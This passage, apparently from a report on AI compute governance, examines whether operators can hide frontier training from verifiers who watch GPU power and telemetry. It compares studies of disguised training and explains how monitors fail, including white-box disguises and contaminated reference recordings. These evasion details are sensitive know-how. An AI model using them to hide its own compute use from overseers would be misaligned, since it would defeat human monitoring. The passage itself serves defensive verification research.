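Masking would do little for an operator hiding a training run, because it conceals the values in a computation and not the computation itself. In the power traces that Kocher and his co-authors published, the 16 rounds of DES are plainly visible without statistical analysis, and a chip with cryptographic masking still has to perform those rounds. If an operator split a model's weights into random shares, the GPU would still run forward passes, backward passes and optimizer updates. It would also do more arithmetic, because it would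 handle several shares in place of each number.

### Obscuring which program is running

A verifier's task is closer to recognising a program than to extracting a key. *Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) tested a system designed to prevent such recognition on ordinary computers. The system continually adjusts the machine so that its power draw follows an artificial, randomly changing target instead of the program's own pattern.

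They tested the system against an observer who knew how it worked, except for its random numbers, and who had trained a neural network on recordings from the protected machine. For comparison, they tried changing the machine's settings at random and holding its power as constant as possible. The table shows how often the observer identified the activity correctly.

| What the observer tried to identify | Random changes | Constant power | Maya | Pure guessing |
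|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 11 programs was running | 94% | 62% | 14% | 9% |
| Which of 4 videos the machine was encoding | 72% | 90% | 24% | 25% |
| Which of 7 web pages the user visited | 51% | 40% | 10% | 14% |

Random changes did poorly because the program's own behaviour remained visible underneath. Constant power failed because the system could correct a change only after it had begun, leaving a small spike at each transition. For the videos, the flat background made those spikes easier to see. The power smoothing that some AI data centres use may therefore not conceal what they are computing.

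Maya nearly eliminated recognition, and in one example the power trace did not show when the program had finished. Programs took 47 per cent longer on average, so throughput fell by about a third. Average power fell by 29 per cent, leaving total energy almost unchanged. An operator might accept a similar delay to a training run, but the figure may differ for GPUs because the tests used general-purpose processors running standard benchmark programs. Chips in a large training run also have to wait for one another, so delays on individual chips could add up to a larger slowdown.

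Maya updated the machine's settings every 20 milliseconds, and reading the power ten times as often did not help the observer recognise the programs. But Pothukuchi and colleagues excluded high-frequency probes that reveal changes over microseconds, and said that defending against them would require a different design built into the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe samples fast enough to capture such changes, so the Maya results apply more directly to telemetry and building meters than to a fast external sensor.

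The system also requires control of the privileged software that manages the whole machine. An owner has that control, but a tenant usually does not.

For a verifier, the largest gap in the evidence is that no one tested whether a machine using Maya looks different from one that isn't. The observer in these tests only had to choose among programs that were all running behind the same disguise. Someone protecting their browsing habits doesn't mind if an eavesdropper notices the disguise, but an operator who has declared inference does, because a signature check could flag the artificial pattern without identifying what it concealed.

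### Hiding consumption behind a battery

Smart electricity meters create a similar problem for households. They record consumption at short intervals, and appliances such as kettles and washing machines have recognisable patterns, so the readings can reveal when people are at home and what they are doing. Like the switched capacitors in a protected chip, a battery between the meter and the house can blur these patterns. It charges when the household uses little electricity and discharges when it uses a lot.

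Conservation of energy limits what the battery can hide. Ignoring losses, the electricity that passes through the meter over any period can differ from what the household used by no more than the battery's capacity. If the capacity is B and the period lasts T hours, the error in the average power is at most

B/T

A battery that stores 10 kilowatt-hours could make average metered power differ from actual consumption by up to 10 kilowatts over one hour, but by only 14 watts over 30 days.

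Information theory gives a way to measure how much the individual readings still reveal. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, a house might use either nothing or one unit of electricity in each period, with equal probability, and have a meter that can register only those two amounts. Without a battery, each reading reveals one bit. With a battery that stores one unit and holds the reading steady whenever it can, the readings still reveal about 0.68 bits per period, because every change shows that the battery had become full or empty. The best randomised rule for running the battery reduces this to 0.5 bits, half of what the readings reveal without a battery.

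A larger battery reduces the leakage. In the same imaginary house, a battery that stores N units can limit it to at most 1/(N + 1) bits per period, so nine units are enough for a tenth of a bit. No finite battery brings it to zero. The randomised rule also leaks less than holding the reading steady, much as Maya did better than constant power, because an observer can learn from every exception to a fixed rule.

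The same limits apply to a data centre's meter. Supplying one megawatt for one second takes about 0.28 kilowatt-hours, so a modest amount of storage could smooth out a power pattern that repeats every few seconds. Hiding one extra megawatt of steady consumption for 30 days would take 720,000 kilowatt-hours of storage. At an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $144 million and conceal electricity worth about $72,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The operator would also have to charge them beforehand, and the meter would record this unless the electricity came from an unmetered source. Since batteries return less energy than they take in, using them would increase total consumption.

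Batteries can therefore hide the timing of work, but they are very poor at hiding a sustained quantity of it. A verifier who relies on a building's meter should give more weight to totals over weeks than to short-term patterns, and check for other sources of power. A battery near the building's entrance also does not change the signal that a sensor picks up on an individual GPU's power cable.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

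A verifier needs much less information than someone stealing a key. The thief has to get every bit of the key right, and a common modern key has 128 bits, while the verifier mainly wants to know whether a machine was training. Training also gives the verifier many chances to measure. Suppose a run takes one step per second, each step contributes one usable comparison, and noise has reduced the SNR to 0.0001. With k at five, the formula for key extraction gives 250,000 steps, or about three days. Doubling the noise would extend this to nearly twelve days, which is still short compared with a training run that lasts months.

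These figures probably overstate the verifier's ability. Kocher's attacker could use the encrypted outputs to calculate how to sort the traces, but a verifier has no equivalent information and must first find the timing of the training steps, which may drift. The operator's noise may also be correlated with the workload or change slowly, in which case averaging removes it less efficiently than the formula implies.

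The power needed to generate noise is a more reliable obstacle for the operator. A GPU running close to its power limit can take little added load, so the operator would have to slow training to make room for the noise. The 370 per cent figure for a cryptographic chip won't apply directly to a GPU, because it depends on the size of the signal and on how many traces the attacker can collect.

An honest operator might also want some noise in its power readings. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025) reviews attacks that used power readings to work out the design of machine-learning models and to recover confidential inputs. A company could reasonably object to a sensor that might reveal this information to a foreign inspector or a competitor. So a verifier can't treat every sign of hiding as proof of cheating, unless the parties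 have agreed in advance which protections are allowed and how they appear to the monitor.

The operator's greatest advantage is that the verifier has to distinguish training from permitted work rather than from an idle machine. In the formula for the number of traces, δ would then be the difference between the signals of covert training and permitted work. Chip designers try to shrink δ by balancing circuits, but manufacturing defects limit how far they can. An operator controls the whole machine and can change its software, so it may be able to shrink δ by making training resemble inference. If δ were zero in everything the verifier measured, averaging more traces would not reveal the training.

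Permitted work also varies, and a verifier can't learn which of its many patterns to expect by observing for longer, just as longer observation didn't resolve the uncertainty behind the β bound. A narrow, well-documented declaration would make the comparison much more precise, whereas an operator allowed to run almost any kind of inference has many more patterns to imitate.

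## Tests of GPU telemetry against disguised training

In a study presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested how well an operator could make training look like something else. Over five rounds, they wrote programs that disguised training, built a classifier to detect them using only GPU telemetry, and then tried new disguises. The classifier detected most of the disguises, including nearly all of those that used several GPUs, but it did much worse against disguises designed with knowledge of how it worked.

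### How the experiment worked

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

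During each run they read the nine NVML signals once per second. They cut the recordings into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and summarised each window in 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as each signal's average, maximum and spread. Others describe change over time, such as whether power rises and falls at regular intervals, or whether power and memory use move together. One reading per second is too slow to show the separate phases of a fast training step, so the classifier has to rely on broader patterns.

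The classifier is a random forest, which combines 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount, and then classifies the window. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the windows. Their combined results give an estimated probability that a window shows training, and the verifier chooses how high that probability must be to raise a flag. Another tree-based method did almost as well. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the classifier needs to use combinations of signals.

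On new runs of undisguised work, the classifier made no mistakes when it was trained on data from all nine GPU models. When it was trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 per cent accurate, so a verifier might not need fresh recordings for every new chip design. When it was trained on a single consumer GPU, however, it often misclassified more than half of the windows from data-centre chips.

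The disguises came in 20 families, which Rahman and Tajdari sorted into six broad classes:

- manipulating how busy the GPU is
- reducing how much memory the program uses
- mimicking other kinds of work
- making training resemble inference
- spreading training over several GPUs in ways meant to hide it
- white-box disguises, designed with knowledge of the classifier

The white-box disguises came in the fifth round. After each round, Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on the new disguises, and in later rounds they also gave it new features.

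### How often the classifier caught disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari lead with an accuracy of 98.2 per cent, the share of all windows that the classifier correctly labelled as training or not. This figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include nearly all of the disguised ones, although they introduce it as a result for undisguised work. The classifier was tested on runs it had not trained on, but it had trained on other runs that used the same disguises. The figure therefore shows how well a monitor would do against disguises its builders already know about.

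The held-out strategy test measures how well the classifier detects unfamiliar disguises. The average detection rate was 95.2 per cent over the 18 families that were not white-box, and 92.2 per cent over all 20. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly quote 98.2 per cent as the average for all 20 held-out families, which implies that the classifier misses under 2 per cent of new disguises, when it missed nearly 8 per cent.

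Detection rates also varied widely around the averages. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the families in each class, first for a classifier trained without any disguises and then for one trained on the other families. Two families that combined several techniques have their own row.

| Class of disguise | Families | No disguises in training data | Held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|
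| Manipulating how busy the GPU is | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Mimicking other kinds of work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combinations | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| White-box | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

An operator wouldn't pick a disguise at random, so the lowest rates are more informative than the averages. An operator with inside knowledge of which disguise the classifier handles badly could choose it immediately, but one without that knowledge could have trouble finding it.

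The 43 per cent comes from white-box disguises of LoRA fine-tuning. White-box disguises of full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, were detected much more often, at 87 per cent. LoRA is poorly suited to building a new frontier model, so these results are somewhat reassuring for a verifier mainly worried about that, but less so if the rules also cover modifications to existing models. The LoRA family had only three variants, so the 43 per cent is a rough estimate.

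Every run in these held-out tests was disguised training, so a classifier that flagged every run would have scored 100 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari don't give a matching false-alarm rate for each test.

They also found that some disguises left traces outside the GPU. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's own power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the machine drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with four of the disguise families, because running the disguise kept the main processor busy. A wall meter can detect this extra draw, which GPU telemetry doesn't cover. The extra hundred watts or so would be harder to notice in a server with eight large GPUs, and an operator might find a way to run the same disguise with less work on the processor.

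### Why new disguises are harder to catch

Once the classifier had trained on a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. This is expected because decision trees can keep adding splits until they separate almost any recorded pattern from the others. But if a new disguise changes the features those splits use, its closest match in the training data may well be ordinary inference.

Rahman and Tajdari tried to reduce the problem by adding features they expected to be hard to fake, such as total energy use. However, an energy reading is ambiguous without a record of the declared work. As the classifier gained features and examples, its results on held-out families rose from 59–100 per cent for the first round's disguises to 98–100 per cent for the fourth round's. In the white-box round that followed, the lowest rate fell to 43 per cent.

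Even the held-out test probably overstates how well the classifier would detect an unfamiliar disguise, because the classifier had already trained on the same two people's other disguises from that round. A better guide is how often each round's classifier detected the next round's disguises before any retraining. Detection rates were 20 to 95 per cent for the second round's disguises, 48 to 57 per cent for the third's, 71 to 100 per cent for the fourth's and 6 to 100 per cent for the fifth's. The difference between the two tests is clearest in the third round, whose disguises made training resemble inference. They evaded the existing classifier about half the time, but their detection rates in the held-out test were 87 per cent or more.

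The verifier's recovery after each round also depended on retraining the classifier with labelled recordings of the new disguise, which Rahman and Tajdari had because they had written the disguise themselves. Such recordings would be scarce in practice, since a real verifier would have to invent the same disguise independently or learn of it from a whistleblower, an inspection or an intelligence service. The operator might finish the training run in the meantime.

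This may explain why people read the results differently. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the monitor has the advantage, while Kimpson and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that telemetry classifiers lose accuracy when operators disguise their workloads. The experiment supports Rahman and Tajdari when the verifier has already recorded the disguise, and Kimpson and colleagues when it has not. A verifier could keep old telemetry and run each new classifier over it, which might catch operators who escaped detection months earlier. That would be too late to stop the training, but the prospect of being caught later could deter some operators.

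### How many alarms would be false

Across the whole collection, Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. About 97 per cent of the windows that the classifier flagged were training. That figure is so high partly because training made up a little over half of all the windows, judging by the reported rates.

At a site where the rules allow only inference, training should be rare. Suppose that one window in 1,000 is training and that the verifier examines a million windows. The classifier would flag 989 of the 1,000 training windows. It would also flag 3.06 per cent of the other 999,000, which is about 30,570. The share of flags that are correct would then be

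989 / (989 + 30,570) ≈ 3.1%

The classifier is exactly as good as before, but about 97 per cent of its flags are now wrong instead of 3 per cent.

The number of false flags would also be a problem. A GPU produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows a day, so one doing only permitted work would generate about 88 false flags daily. Ten thousand such GPUs would generate around 880,000, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

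One remedy is to wait for several flags before acting. A flag is about 32 times as likely from a training window as from a permitted one (0.989 / 0.0306). The odds that the GPU is training start at 1 to 999, and each flag multiplies them by about 32, provided the classifier's errors in different windows are independent.

| Flags in a row | Odds that the GPU is training | Share of such alarms that are correct | Training detected |
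|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 31 | 3% | 98.9% |
| 2 | About even | 51% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 34 to 1 | 97% | 96.7% |

On these assumptions, three windows would almost solve the problem. However, windows from the same run are not independent. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, each window shares half its readings with the next. Spacing the windows out would remove this overlap, but the bigger problem is that they all come from the same program. A harmless program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in later ones too.

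In the extreme case, all the false alarms would come from about 3 per cent of permitted programs that always look like training. A second or third flag would then add no information, and only about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct however long the verifier watched. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's results point in this direction. Their classifier was 98.15 per cent accurate with five-second windows and between 98.2 and 99.0 per cent accurate with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from momentary noise, up to 24 times as much data should have removed far more of them. The true share of correct alarms after three flags lies somewhere between 3 and 97 per cent. Narrowing that range would require a false-alarm rate for whole runs, which they don't report.

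The verifier could also set a stricter threshold. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 90 per cent, the same million windows would produce 900 correct flags and 999 false ones, so almost half the flags would be correct. These rates are hypothetical, because Rahman and Tajdari say the threshold is adjustable but don't publish how much raising it would reduce detection. Detection would probably fall most for disguised training, because a partly successful disguise lowers the classifier's confidence, and a stricter threshold discards low-confidence cases.

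Large training runs occupy thousands of GPUs for months, so a verifier can look for large groups of chips flagged together and ignore isolated flags. But a large inference service also runs the same program on thousands of chips, and if that program happens to look like training, all of them will be flagged together.

### Whether the operator can study the detector

The white-box scenario that Rahman and Tajdari describe is unlikely when a cloud company monitors its tenants, because the company does not have to show them its classifier and can replace it at any time.

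Under a treaty between rival states, however, both sides would probably insist on inspecting the detector. One objection raised in online discussion of the paper is that white-box disguise would then be the normal case, and that a verifier should judge the technology by how it performs against it. The objection is persuasive, because a state would want to check that a rival's monitoring software did not steal secrets or produce false accusations.

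Rahman and Tajdari designed the white-box disguises against the fourth round's classifier, which detected between 6 and 100 per cent of them. The 43 to 87 per cent detection rates come from a later version, which had new features and was trained on more examples of ordinary inference and on the other white-box disguises. These rates therefore describe an operator who knows an earlier classifier but not the one in use. If a treaty required the verifier to disclose every new version before using it, the 6 per cent rate would be the better guide to the worst case.

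The parties might be able to agree on the signals and the procedure for training the classifier while the verifier keeps secret which chips it will examine and when. This secrecy would help against an operator who disguises training only some of the time, but not against one who always does. The verifier could also keep the trained classifier secret, though an operator could build a similar one from the same recordings and practise evading it.

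The test covered only one round with two white-box families, so Rahman and Tajdari say further rounds are needed to learn whether the classifier becomes more resistant or whether an operator with access to it can always defeat it.

### A more detailed but slower alternative

WAVE, a scheme that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler to read 24 counters for each small program that runs on the GPU. Its overhead is 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. Their own classifier is more accurate and has no measurable effect on speed.

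The two accuracy figures measure different things, as Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge. The code for the system, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model is at least as large as the operator claims, or no larger than claimed. In one test, the software should pass a model a third larger than the promised minimum and flag one a fifth smaller. A customer could use such a check to make sure that a cloud company had not substituted a cheaper model, which telemetry that distinguishes training from inference does not show.

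A verifier might still use WAVE for occasional checks on declared inference. The operator would notice the slowdown, so the check would show only what the machine was running at that moment.

Both approaches need genuine readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for timing and memory signals that could still be useful when a verifier can't trust the GPU's built-in telemetry.

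### From eight GPUs to a frontier training run

The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging for governance, because training a frontier model takes many GPUs. GPUs that train a model together must constantly exchange data, and Rahman and Tajdari think this traffic gives the classifier more information. None of their nine signals measures NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so the classifier could detect the traffic only through its effects on other readings.

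The detection rate of at least 99.6 per cent was measured on four families of disguise, all from the fourth round. None was a white-box disguise, and even a classifier that had never trained on disguises caught at least 72 per cent of them. An operator who knew the classifier and concentrated on multi-GPU training might evade detection more often.

The largest machine in the experiment had eight GPUs. At 10^15 operations per second each, eight GPUs would need almost 400 years to reach the 10^26 operations in the former US reporting rule. A frontier run would connect thousands of servers through a network, a setup Rahman and Tajdari did not test. They expect the extra communication to make training more distinctive. That is plausible, but an operator of a larger system also has more ways to divide up the work.

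The runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each (1,404 runs in about 65 hours). Start-up therefore made up a substantial part of many recordings, and some of the classifier's features describe what happens when a program starts. A verifier who occasionally samples a months-long run would rarely see the start. Long runs also include pauses, restarts and changes of settings that a three-minute recording is unlikely to capture.

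The choice of permitted work may matter even more. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not record inference for many simultaneous users, which a commercial AI data centre runs for much of the day. The false-alarm rate at such a site could therefore be higher or lower than their 3.06 per cent. They also tested only NVIDIA chips and disguises written in PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI. An operator who wrote custom low-level code would have finer control over the GPU's behaviour.

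Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes Rahman's plans for further tests that would add thermal cameras, microphones and magnetic sensors, partly because an operator could forge NVML readings. The budget covers six consumer GPUs, so the tests should provide more evidence about the value of independent sensors than about frontier-scale training.

Rahman and Tajdari also claim that, with trustworthy telemetry, the remaining disguises would be uneconomic at frontier scale. They did not test this claim, give no figures for throughput penalties, and leave the cost of white-box disguises to future work. Gargiulo and Kulp measured penalties of about 28 to 69 per cent for four disguises on a single GPU. If the same penalties applied to a run that normally needs 10,000 chips, the operator would need roughly 14,000 to 33,000 chips to finish on time.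 With the original 10,000, a four-month run would take between five and a half and thirteen months.

Overhead like this could ruin a company racing its competitors. A government that considered a secret model vital to its security might accept the overhead, especially if it already had the chips and could wait.

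## Tests of external current sensors

Telemetry is useful evidence only if the readings are genuine, but the operator normally controls the software that reports them. A sensor on the GPU's power cable bypasses that software. In the autumn of 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp, and then Kimpson, used such a sensor to look for disguised training. They detected most of it, but only on a single GPU and with disguises that nobody had adjusted to evade the detector.

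### How the probe works

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, which bends into a loop around the cable, so the verifier doesn't have to cut or unplug anything to fit it. Whenever the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a small voltage in the coil:

v = M × ΔI/Δt

Here v is the voltage, ΔI is the change in current over a short time Δt, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's dimensions. A circuit adds up these voltages to reconstruct the rises and falls of the current. Because a steady current produces no voltage, the probe records the timing of changes in the workload but can't supply the total energy that the β bound of Kimpson and colleagues requires.

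The signal travels from the coil to a recorder that the verifier also owns. No program on the GPU or its server handles the reading, so an operator can't falsify it by changing software. But the operator can still disguise the work or tamper with the probe. Kimpson assumes the operator can't touch the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp say a real deployment would need protection against tampering and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

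Besides the power from its cable, a GPU on a plug-in card draws up to 75 watts through its slot, according to *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025), and the supply voltage can shift under load. The paper's open-source instrument measures current and voltage on both routes 20,000 times a second, whereas the paper reports that NVIDIA's built-in power sensor gives about ten new readings a second. The instrument's parts cost less than €100, so equipping 100,000 GPUs would take about €10 million in parts. That is little compared with the price of the chips, although installation and security would add to it.

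A sensor that takes roughly 38,000 samples a second might be fast enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to that rate from almost ten million samples a second, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent.

### Recognising programs when nobody is hiding

Researchers had identified programs from external power readings well before anyone tried it on AI training. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Copos and Peisert put one sensor on the supply to a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They wanted to help supercomputing centres detect misuse, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine.

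A random forest classifier trained on recordings of ten standard scientific test programs recognised three of them without error when one program ran at a time. It detected another only 3 per cent of the time because that program's power pattern resembled those of others. Adding several programs' recordings together to imitate a busy rack reduced accuracy. The classifier remained most accurate for programs with heavy, distinctive loads, and it still identified one of these about 93 per cent of the time with ten others added.

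In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment with external meters on a different kind of machine. They scored 98 per cent for one version of the test programs and 85 per cent for another, on a measure that combines missed programs with false matches.

These results show that the method works on ordinary computers when users behave normally. Neither group tested a user who was trying to avoid detection, and Copos and Peisert explicitly set that problem aside.

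### Disguised training on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded five-second traces from one H200 while it ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Of their 930 ordinary traces, 170 are of inference, 510 of training and 250 of other activity, such as sorting, copying data or sitting idle. The training traces cover full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation.

Their classifier consists of two random forests. One detects whether a trace shows AI work, and the other classifies AI work as training or inference. Both use 30 features that describe the signal's shape, such as how strongly it varies at different frequencies and how regularly it repeats, but not its overall size. On models absent from the training data, the classifier labelled 97 per cent of traces correctly. Labelling every trace as training would have been correct for 55 per cent.

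However, the inference in these tests was unusually simple. Every inference trace records a model running prefill (reading prompts) in a continuous loop. None includes decode (generating answers), which *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) describes as the dominant operation in serving language models. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not reliably indicate how often a working chatbot service would set off the classifier.

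They then recorded 680 traces of training under four families of disguise. For four of the models, they also measured how much the disguises reduced throughput, in training tokens per second, compared with undisguised full fine-tuning.

| Family of disguise | Detection, no disguises in training data | Detection, held-out family | Throughput penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
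| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95 per cent intervals, estimated from the differences among the 17 models. Training the classifier on other disguises improved its detection of every family it had not already detected perfectly. The classifier always detected the disguise with the lowest overhead, which was 28 per cent on one model.

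Diluted LoRA is the exception, and its true speed penalty is higher than the table shows. Ordinary LoRA trains much faster than full fine-tuning, so an operator who could have used LoRA openly loses more than 34 to 69 per cent of that speed. However, the penalties for both kinds of dilution are calculated as if the added inference were useless, and an operator with paying customers might have a use for it.

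The held-out tests were also somewhat easier than real verification could be. Before being tested on diluted LoRA, the classifier had trained on all 17 models and on ordinary LoRA and ordinary dilution, which the disguise combines. In a separate test that held out models but included every disguise in training, detection of diluted LoRA rose to between 86 and 100 per cent. Unfamiliar disguises therefore reduced detection more than unfamiliar models did, but no test combined the two, although a real verifier could face both at once.

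### Why the optimizer update stands out

Memory speed limits the optimizer update, so power dips while the update runs. Suppose a model has 14 billion 16-bit (two-byte) weights and trains with Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight. For each weight, the update reads four numbers (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes three back. That is 14 bytes per weight, or 196 gigabytes in total. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes a second, so by this rough calculation the dip lasts at least 41 milliseconds.

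During those 41 milliseconds, the chip performs perhaps a dozen operations per weight. The forward and backward passes need about six operations per weight per token, so a batch of 4,096 tokens requires almost 25,000 operations per weight. At 10^15 operations a second, the passes last at least a third of a second. The current therefore stays high for several hundred milliseconds, dips for a few dozen, and rises again when the next step begins.

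Measurements by other groups fit this account. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* measured an H100's memory power separately and found that memory operations draw much less power than computation. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs and found a short burst of high power in each forward pass, followed by a longer and more variable backward pass.

Inference can cause dips too, so a dip alone doesn't prove that a GPU is training. Wang and colleagues found repeating swings during inference as the GPU alternated between prefill and decode, and *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* recorded regular drops while the server's CPU decided which requests to run next. A detector has to distinguish a training update from these inference patterns by its depth, duration and mix of frequencies.

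Gargiulo and Kulp used this idea to improve their weakest result. Diluted LoRA evaded the classifier because its brief updates hardly change features that summarise the entire five-second trace. They added a rule that relabels a trace as training if it contains a brief, deep dip with the frequencies expected of an update. Detection of diluted LoRA rose to between 98 and 100 per cent. With the rule, even the classifier trained on no disguises reached 90 to 100 per cent.

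This is a substantial improvement, but it isn't a true held-out result, because the researchers designed the rule after seeing which disguise succeeded. They also tuned it to cause no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they tuned it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it caused some false alarms. The recordings include no decode, so nobody knows how often the pauses in a busy chatbot service would trigger the rule.

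Gargiulo and Kulp compare their result with the 43 per cent that Rahman and Tajdari obtained from telemetry for a similar disguise, and suggest that the probe's speed explains the difference. This is plausible because a dip lasting milliseconds can fall between telemetry readings a second apart. But the telemetry figure comes from disguises designed with knowledge of a classifier, and the probe has not been tested against disguises designed that way.

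### Checking the current against declared work

Kimpson tested a signature check, which learns only from declared work. To evade it, an operator has to make training look like one particular kind of permitted work. This should be harder than evading a classifier, which only requires making training look like something else.

The study used an H200 and the same type of coil, and recorded 23.4 hours of current in long, continuous runs. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The disguises fell into five families: time-sharing with inference, co-location (training that runs alongside inference in spare capacity), irregular timing, padding and power capping.

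The check is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees built without labels. Each tree repeatedly splits the recordings at a random value of a randomly chosen feature until every recording is alone or nearly so. Unusual recordings take fewer splits to separate because they have fewer close neighbours. The average number of splits across 500 trees gives each five-second window a score for how unusual it is, and the verifier sets the alarm threshold using separate recordings of declared work.

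The check had not learned from any disguises, so every family of disguises served as a held-out test. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in each. It then ran as a continuous monitor on a day of recordings and detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden in declared inference, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds, but 47 episodes began while an alarm was already active and so didn't have to trigger one. All 188 episodes used time-sharing, so the monitor's response to the other families in continuous use is unknown.

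An alarm from a signature check supports a weaker accusation than one from a classifier, because it shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, and an inspector would still have to find out what. The signature check was in alarm for 99.8 per cent of the time that the GPU ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, while a classifier that Kimpson ran for comparison raised no alarm. The signature check also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update.

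The approaches performed more similarly than these differences suggest. A classifier trained on the same GPU, with the declared work among its examples, also detected all 188 episodes. Classifiers that Kimpson built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces did worse on the new recordings. One trained on examples that included disguises detected all three co-location runs but flagged every window of declared prefill as training. Another, trained without disguises, flagged only 2.4 per cent of prefill but missed one co-location run completely. Differences between the two recording set-ups may partly explain these failures, but a verifier that built a classifier in its own laboratory could not have predicted either one.

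### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check avoids that transfer problem because it learns from the monitored chip itself. But the operator controls that chip, so the check is only as reliable as its reference, the set of recordings that represents declared work. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can make the check fail.

In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. When the reference left out idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the GPU's idle time. This can happen without any cheating, since an inspector might forget to record one of the declared workloads.

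In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on permitted work. An honest mistake can also cause this, because the check learns what is normal from some reference recordings and uses others to set its alarm threshold. Suppose, with invented scores, that the check has learned only decode, which scores below 0.5. Hidden training scores 0.7, and idling scores 0.8 because it looks nothing like decode. If only decode recordings set the threshold, it might be 0.55, and the monitor flags both training and idling. If the threshold recordings also include idling, the threshold must be about 0.8 to accept it, and the monitor misses the hidden training.

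In the real test, this mistake made the monitor miss all 188 episodes. The monitor raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to work perfectly.

Contaminated reference data can have the same effect. If the operator trains while the verifier is recording the reference, the check may classify training as normal, or the threshold may rise so high that training doesn't exceed it. Kimpson simulated both cases, and in both the monitor missed hidden training without raising alarms on declared work. A verifier therefore can't treat a lack of alarms as evidence of compliance without evidence that the monitor works.

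The most direct safeguard is a positive control, in which the verifier runs work it knows is training and confirms that the monitor flags it. This check immediately exposed the silent failure caused by the idling mistake. The faulty monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of ordinary training windows, while the working one flagged 100 per cent.

Passing such a test isn't enough, because contamination could leave a monitor able to detect ordinary training but not training disguised to look more like the declared work. Kimpson concludes that the controls have to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. So the verifier again has to imagine the operator's disguises, which the signature check was supposed to avoid. The problem is smaller than before, because the examples are needed only to test the monitor, not to train it.

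Inspectors should also witness the reference recordings, under conditions in which the operator can't train, and spread them over several days. In one exploratory test, a monitor with a reference made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. With the full reference, which covered several sessions, it flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows recorded over five days. The verifier should then test the monitor on permitted work left out of the reference, to learn how it reacts to an honest change in workload.

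### What one false alarm means at scale

On the test day, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. For a single GPU this seems tolerable. If the same rate applied independently to each of 100,000 GPUs, the number of alarms per hour would be

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400

If an inspector needed ten minutes to deal with each one, 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work at any moment.

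The estimate is extremely uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Assuming that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the standard 95 per cent interval for one observed event runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 events. For 100,000 GPUs, that is about 290 to 63,000 alarms an hour.

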